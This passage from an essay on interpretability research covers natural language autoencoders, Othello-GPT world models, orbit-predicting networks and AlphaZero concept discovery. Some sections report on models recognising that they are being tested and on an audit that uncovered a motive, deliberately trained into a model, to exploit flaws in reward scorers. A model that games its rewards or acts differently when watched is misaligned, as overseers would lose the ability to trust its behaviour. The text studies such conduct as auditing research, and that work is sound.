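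Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This could count against the argument, but deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld think we should expect this pattern if the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth, since true claims about a text are usually the closest to it. All the deleted claims were also about the text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what a state does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a related distinction between how much a claim matters for the reconstruction and how much it matters for the target model, and reports that the two differ in practice.

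### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to find hypotheses, which they then check by other methods. They don't treat reconstruction as proof either. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, the model reported the correct result of a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an analysis with sparse features supported this.

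Their most direct check changes the description and then the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited it throughout, turning "rabbit" into "mouse", "habit" into "house" and "carrots" into "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference,

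Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original),

and added it to the model's real activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen strength α:

*h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

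This is good evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, and that the edited words correspond to a direction the model uses. The evidence that the description captured a complete plan is weaker. When the researchers replaced the entire activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

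Adding Δ might also just make the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations. This made odd answers more common than when they added a random direction, even though the edit added no odd number to the text. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

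Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits have effects but think those effects support the intervention rather than the reconstruction score. "Mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different region of activations, and only the model's later behaviour shows what a state in that region does. They also doubt the developers' suggestion that the second experiment reveals a belief about rewards. The model may have responded to the added difference as it would to a new instruction in its prompt.

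The same disagreement arises over whether a model recognises that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of problems from a well-known programming test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The experiments are evidence that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that this state is a belief about being tested.

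### Invented details

Claims about the input are easy to check, and many are false. The descriptions of the couplet, for example, quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named people and things and 24% of its claims about details. False claims are often close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a real chronicle of the right dynasty, but the text didn't mention that chronicle.

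Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model rated 76% to 93% of the assertions in their descriptions as unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet given only a description, a judge model still picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. A false detail can help the reconstructor if it is close enough to the truth. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name and the description gave three false ones, which together still made it clear that the passage was about somebody's real name.

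Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders of their own, and unsupported claims and writing faults became more common in the descriptions as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in theirs stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth directly in the last 50 rounds of training. A judge model raised the verbalizer's reward for claims that fitted the text or its likely continuations and lowered it for false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on other tests. When they used such a reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, it described a notice about a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation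 announcement". The reward also can't apply to claims about the model's reasoning, because the judge has nothing to compare them with.

### Topics, details and motives

Denamganaï measured what a reader can learn from the descriptions by using lineups of short accounts of a conversation. The score for each reader was

(result with the evidence − result with shuffled evidence) ÷ (perfect result − result with shuffled evidence).

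When the false accounts described other conversations, readers of the Qwen descriptions scored 58 to 74%. When the false accounts described the same conversation with one or two claims changed, a language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored 92 to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions therefore convey a conversation's topic fairly well but are a poor guide to which of two similar accounts is true.

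They can also reveal information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions were therefore more useful than the input, a test that the methods in Li's first experiment failed. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better with the text alone, so the information was in the text and Qwen had only failed to use it.

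Questions about why a model did something are harder. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, the hint had caused the error. A judge model had to determine from the verbalizer's description whether this had happened. Its performance improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. In Denamganaï's similar experiment on two other models, however, the descriptions never mentioned the hint even though a probe found its influence in the activations.

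More training can remove useful content from the descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions of how Qwen might have solved a mathematics problem became less informative after the first 100 rounds, although reconstruction kept improving. When a verbalizer has limited space, training favors dropping such content if quoting the text improves reconstruction more. One version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

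Anthropic's researchers look for themes in the descriptions and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because they found that these are more often true. These themes and claims can be enough to start an investigation. In one exercise, an automated auditor had to discover why a model behaved strangely, such as by putting chocolate in every recipe. The model's trainers had given it a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts when it could use the descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools.

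The researchers could count these successes because they knew the motive. Šekrst and Geld point out that nobody knows the motive of a model suspected of real deception, the case in which auditors would most like to rely on the descriptions. They propose separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until someone has changed the state and observed the model's behaviour.

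## Testing concepts where the facts are known or can be changed

In the auditing exercise, researchers could tell when the auditor was right because other people had planted the motive. Many researchers get the same advantage by studying networks in small artificial worlds whose facts they know completely. In a board game, for example, a short program can work out the position from the list of moves, so nobody has to judge what a picture shows.

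### Why researchers use small worlds

Suppose one method indicates that a network recognises dogs by their muzzles, and another indicates that it relies on their paws. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody knows what the network actually uses, so they can't be checked directly. But if a network only adds up its inputs, each input contributes exactly its own value to the total, so a method that gives any other answer is wrong. Korznikov's team ran this kind of test on sparse autoencoders, using artificial activations built from known directions.

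A common objection is that these tests work only because researchers already have the right concepts for the small world. "Square", "disc" and "turn" are exact, and together they describe everything that can happen in a simple board game. Testing a network's concept of honesty in the same way would require an equally exact account of honesty, which nobody has. A method that finds discs on a board may also fail on photographs or ordinary text, whose structure may differ in kind as well as in complexity.

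Success in a small world doesn't show that a method will work elsewhere. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find a known concept in a simple network is unlikely to be reliable in a complicated one. In the best-known example, the researchers knew every fact about the game but still began with the wrong concepts.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with four discs on the board, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

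Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far, with each move written as one of 60 tokens. They never told the network that the tokens stood for squares, or which squares were next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, the error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02%.

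They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can use only weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the 27% error rate on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, which had an extra layer, was wrong about as few as 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 25% on the random network.

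To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, counting each move that appeared in only one list as an error. In 1,000 positions that can arise in a game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable positions are the harder test because the network can't have learned how to respond to them from examples.

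### "Black" or "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work almost perfectly on the same network when discs are labelled by owner rather than by colour. The researchers labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Method | Best accuracy |
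|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white and empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white and empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours and empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let *s* be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If the activations contain *s* and *t*, a linear probe for "black" needs weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *c* such that *as* + *bt* is above *c* for black discs and below it for white ones. The four possible cases require

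- *a* + *b* > *c* (mine on black's turn, so black)
- −*a* − *b* > *c* (yours on white's turn, so black)
- −*a* + *b* < *c* (yours on black's turn, so white)
- *a* − *b* < *c* (mine on white's turn, so white).

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives 0 > 2*c*, and adding the two for white discs gives 0 < 2*c*, so no threshold satisfies both. A nonlinear probe can solve the problem by combining *s* with *t*, as Li's probe presumably did. The linear probe for colours still reached 75%, partly because empty squares are the same under both sets of labels.

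The new labels also made it easier to edit the board. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Erasing a disc this way gave an average of 0.02 errors.

In one sense, the new labels are only a better description of the network's concept, not a discovery of it. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" and back without losing information. Both kinds of probe recover the same boards, and edits based on either work about equally well.

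But they also revealed something about the network that could have been otherwise. The direction for "mine" responds to black discs on black's turn and to white discs on white's turn, so "black" would be the wrong name for it. Evidence that doesn't come from the probe also supports "mine", because some of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to the current one, draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's. This might be useful because the legal moves in Othello would stay the same if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player. A network that only has to predict legal moves therefore doesn't need "black", and the selection-based theory of reference would favour "mine" for the same reason.

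Somebody had to think of "mine" before the probes could test for it. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and they describe a case in which the choice of concept is less clear. In a hypothetical model of physics, a neuron's activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. Someone could call this a distorted representation of distance, but Newton's law of gravity contains the squared distance, so it could equally be an exact representation of the quantity the model needs.

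The board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happens more often as the game goes on. The network may be using a quicker rule, since most of the squares are full by then and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the board still worked in this part of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network seems to use both the board and a quicker rule.

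To find evidence that doesn't depend on probes, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and aligned their internal states. They used the method that Lample's team had used for languages, without specifying which states matched. They report up to 99% accuracy and regard this as a counterexample to the view that a system trained on symbols alone can't solve the symbol grounding problem. The result is good evidence that different models learn the same structure. But an alignment between two models can't show by itself that the structure is a board, which the researchers know from the rules that generated the games. Even with the most training data, the models also learned the game imperfectly. All of them had error rates below 0.1% when predicting one move, but 2.8 to 6.2% when predicting two in a row.

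### Criteria for a world model

Researchers often describe results like these by saying that a network has a "world model", but they mean different things by it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. Its network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its activations into a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In symbols,

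*g*(*z*) = φ(*w*),

where *w* is the state of the world, *z* is the activations the network computes when it observes that state, φ simplifies the world and *g* reads the simplified version from the activations. Both functions have to be simple, because otherwise *g* could do all the work itself.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The table applies them to the board in Othello-GPT.

| Condition | What it excludes | Othello-GPT |
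|---|---|---|
| Simple | A probe that works out the answer for itself | Met by the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" |
| Learned | Anything an equally simple function could read from the input | Probably met for the owner of a disc, but not for whether a square is empty |
| Emergent | Anything a simple function could read from the output | Probably met, because different boards can have the same legal moves |
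| Causal | Information that makes no difference to the output | Met, because edits change the predicted moves |
| Causally complete | Cases in which something else also affects the output | Probably not met, because of the quicker rule late in the game |

The concept "this square is empty" fails the "learned" condition because the list of moves already contains the answer, so finding it in the activations tells us little about what the network has computed. The same problem arises with language models whose activations contain a map of the world's cities. Simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough version of that map, so the network may have done little more than preserve it.

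The definition of a world model doesn't require perfect accuracy. It allows for local world models, which hold only in some situations, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems have only this kind. Even perfect accuracy isn't enough to show that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a long table of move sequences without containing any model of the game.

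In a board game, φ is an exact rule. Nobody can write such a rule for something like a person's mood, so the researchers suggest accepting any φ that people can understand and having people apply it. The sentiment neuron then qualifies as a world model, with human labellers judging each reviewer's feelings. It also meets the causal condition, because fixing it at a high or low value makes the network write positive or negative reviews. But this makes human classification the standard again, with all its problems.

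### Predicting orbits without forces

A network can predict its world almost perfectly and still not contain the concepts that scientists would use to explain it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

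*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. The researchers then ran three tests.

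1. They briefly trained copies of the network on 100 small sets of data. In each set, the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next in Newtonian mechanics. A network that had learned to sort orbits by these quantities should generalise in the same way. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.
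2. They trained the network to predict the force on planets in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. Its predictions for the rest were poor.
3. They trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't include the distance at all.

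The program found Newton's law every time when it used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search didn't cause the failure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on rules of thumb that don't carry over to new tasks.

They applied the same kind of test to networks trained on Othello. If a network sorts games by their boards, then after brief training on a new task it should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 on this, where 1 is perfect, while one with no training on the game scored 0.71. The trained network did worse than the untrained one at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84. The researchers found that networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. One trained to draw the board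 often put discs in the wrong places but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. The driving network similarly merged red lights and pedestrians into a "reason to stop".

These results and Nanda's can both be true because the two experiments test different things. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses the board to predict moves, while Vafa's test shows that networks like it don't readily use the board for anything else. A probe is trained to find the board, but a network learning a new task from a few examples may use other information in its activations.

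In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens' embeddings were random at first, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, explaining 86% of the variance, and the positions it recovered from a circular orbit formed a blurred cloud. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances, although this one might have stored the positions in a form that linear probes can't read.

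Liu and colleagues then trained networks on simpler data, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough, because for a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. With more positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. The table shows how much of the variance in each quantity linear probes explained.

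| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

The researchers call these a Newtonian and a Keplerian world model. The evidence for the Newtonian one is weaker than it looks in the figure. In the equation above, the acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of three positions. Two of them are the network's input and the third is the correct output, so a probe might recover the force from a network that never used it to calculate its prediction. To rule this out, someone would have to edit the network's representation of the force and check whether the planet's predicted path changes to match.

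The Keplerian networks were also the better predictors. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's concepts would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but ellipses describe the orbits they studied as accurately as forces do. Someone who probed only for forces would have concluded that the networks with 100 positions had learned the physics badly, when they had learned a different part of it well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to know what to probe for, so the objection about already having the right concepts applies even here.

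### What interventions can separate

Interventions rule out the mistake of naming a state that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version of Othello-GPT that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of larger versions, but editing the board in those activations didn't change its moves accordingly. In a four-layer version, the edits worked much as they did in the full network, a difference that the probes alone would not have revealed.

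In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question to explain what different experiments can establish. In a language model that refuses some harmful requests, a probe can show that a certain activation goes together with refusal. An intervention can show that changing the activation makes refusal more or less common. The hardest question is about a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted. Evidence that answers a question lower on the ladder isn't enough to answer one higher up.

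A successful intervention may show less than it seems to. If changing one part of a network changes its behaviour, that part is enough to produce the change, but the network may have other ways to produce the same behaviour. A direction that makes a model more polite gives people a way to control it, but may affect several concepts at once. The edit that replaced a rhyme about a rabbit with one about a mouse has the same limits. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported.

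An experiment can distinguish two concepts only if it includes a change that affects them differently. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns features from pairs of texts that differ in some way. If sentiment varies separately from topic in these pairs, the method provably recovers sentiment under certain assumptions. If the two always change together, it recovers only a mixture of them, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't separate them.

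Suppose a researcher is studying a model that predicts Othello moves. On black's turn, she adds the direction for "mine" to the model's representation of a white disc, and the predicted moves change as if the disc were black. The result fits "black" as well as "mine", and more edits on black's turns would not show which is right. She needs to make the same edit on white's turn, when "mine" means white.

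| Turn | Disc before the edit | Result if the direction means "mine" | Result if it means "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | White | Becomes black | Becomes black |
| White's | Black | Becomes white | Stays black |

Nanda and colleagues' successful edits support "mine" over "black" because they used the same directions for both players' turns. Similarly, air pressure sometimes changes while the temperature doesn't, which is how people found out that open thermometers respond to both.

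An edit inside a network can separate things that always occur together in the data, as it did with the unreachable Othello boards. In Othello, the rules determine which moves should follow from an altered board. No such rules apply if a researcher raises a feature that might track dogs or grass while the network processes a picture of an empty car park. If the output changes from "car park" to "dog", the feature might represent dogs, or it might represent grass, which the network associates with dogs. Once the researcher has thought of grass as an alternative, she would learn more by changing the input, for example by showing the network a dog on a sofa and a lawn with no dog.

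### Chess concepts that came from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), researchers searched its activations for concepts that chess players use and found many close matches. This is some evidence that the concepts reflect the game and not only human habits, since AlphaZero didn't learn from human games.

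A list of human concepts may miss what makes such a program strong. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. They take this to mean that the deeper layers represent chess in a way alien to people. But a low score may also mean that the network stores a familiar concept in an unexpected form, as with the linear probes for black discs.

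Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from the machine. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with worse ones from the same position and looked for a direction *v* in the activations such that

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

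at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activation in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ the activation in a worse one. They kept *v* as simple as possible by favouring directions with few nonzero entries. Each direction was a candidate for a concept that motivates a plan, and nobody had to name it.

They then kept only the candidates that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, then checked whether this student chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A concept counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

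Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
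| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

This is probably the best example of people learning a concept that a machine had first, but the study was small and had no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual, though Schut and colleagues consider this less likely with players who routinely search for surprising ideas. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to test these explanations. The researchers did make this comparison with the student networks, and those trained on examples of a concept learned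 it faster than those trained on random positions. But the networks trained on concept examples also improved more on random positions, so the examples seem to have taught them something about chess in general.

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a better standard than another person's opinion, because AlphaZero learned from winning and losing games under fixed rules. But the standard still comes from the system under study, and a grandmaster who found a different but equally good move would have got no credit. Playing the positions out, or measuring whether the grandmasters' results improved, would have tested the concepts more directly.

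In some puzzles, people can follow why the move works. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, and several moves later White could sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

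Knowing why one move works doesn't tell us what the concept is. Schut and colleagues describe this one as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but they admit their description may be incomplete and that it isn't clear what unites the examples from AlphaZero's perspective. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. This improvement may have come from learning AlphaZero's concept, or only from learning that a quiet move can prepare a sacrifice, which would have been enough to solve some of the same puzzles.
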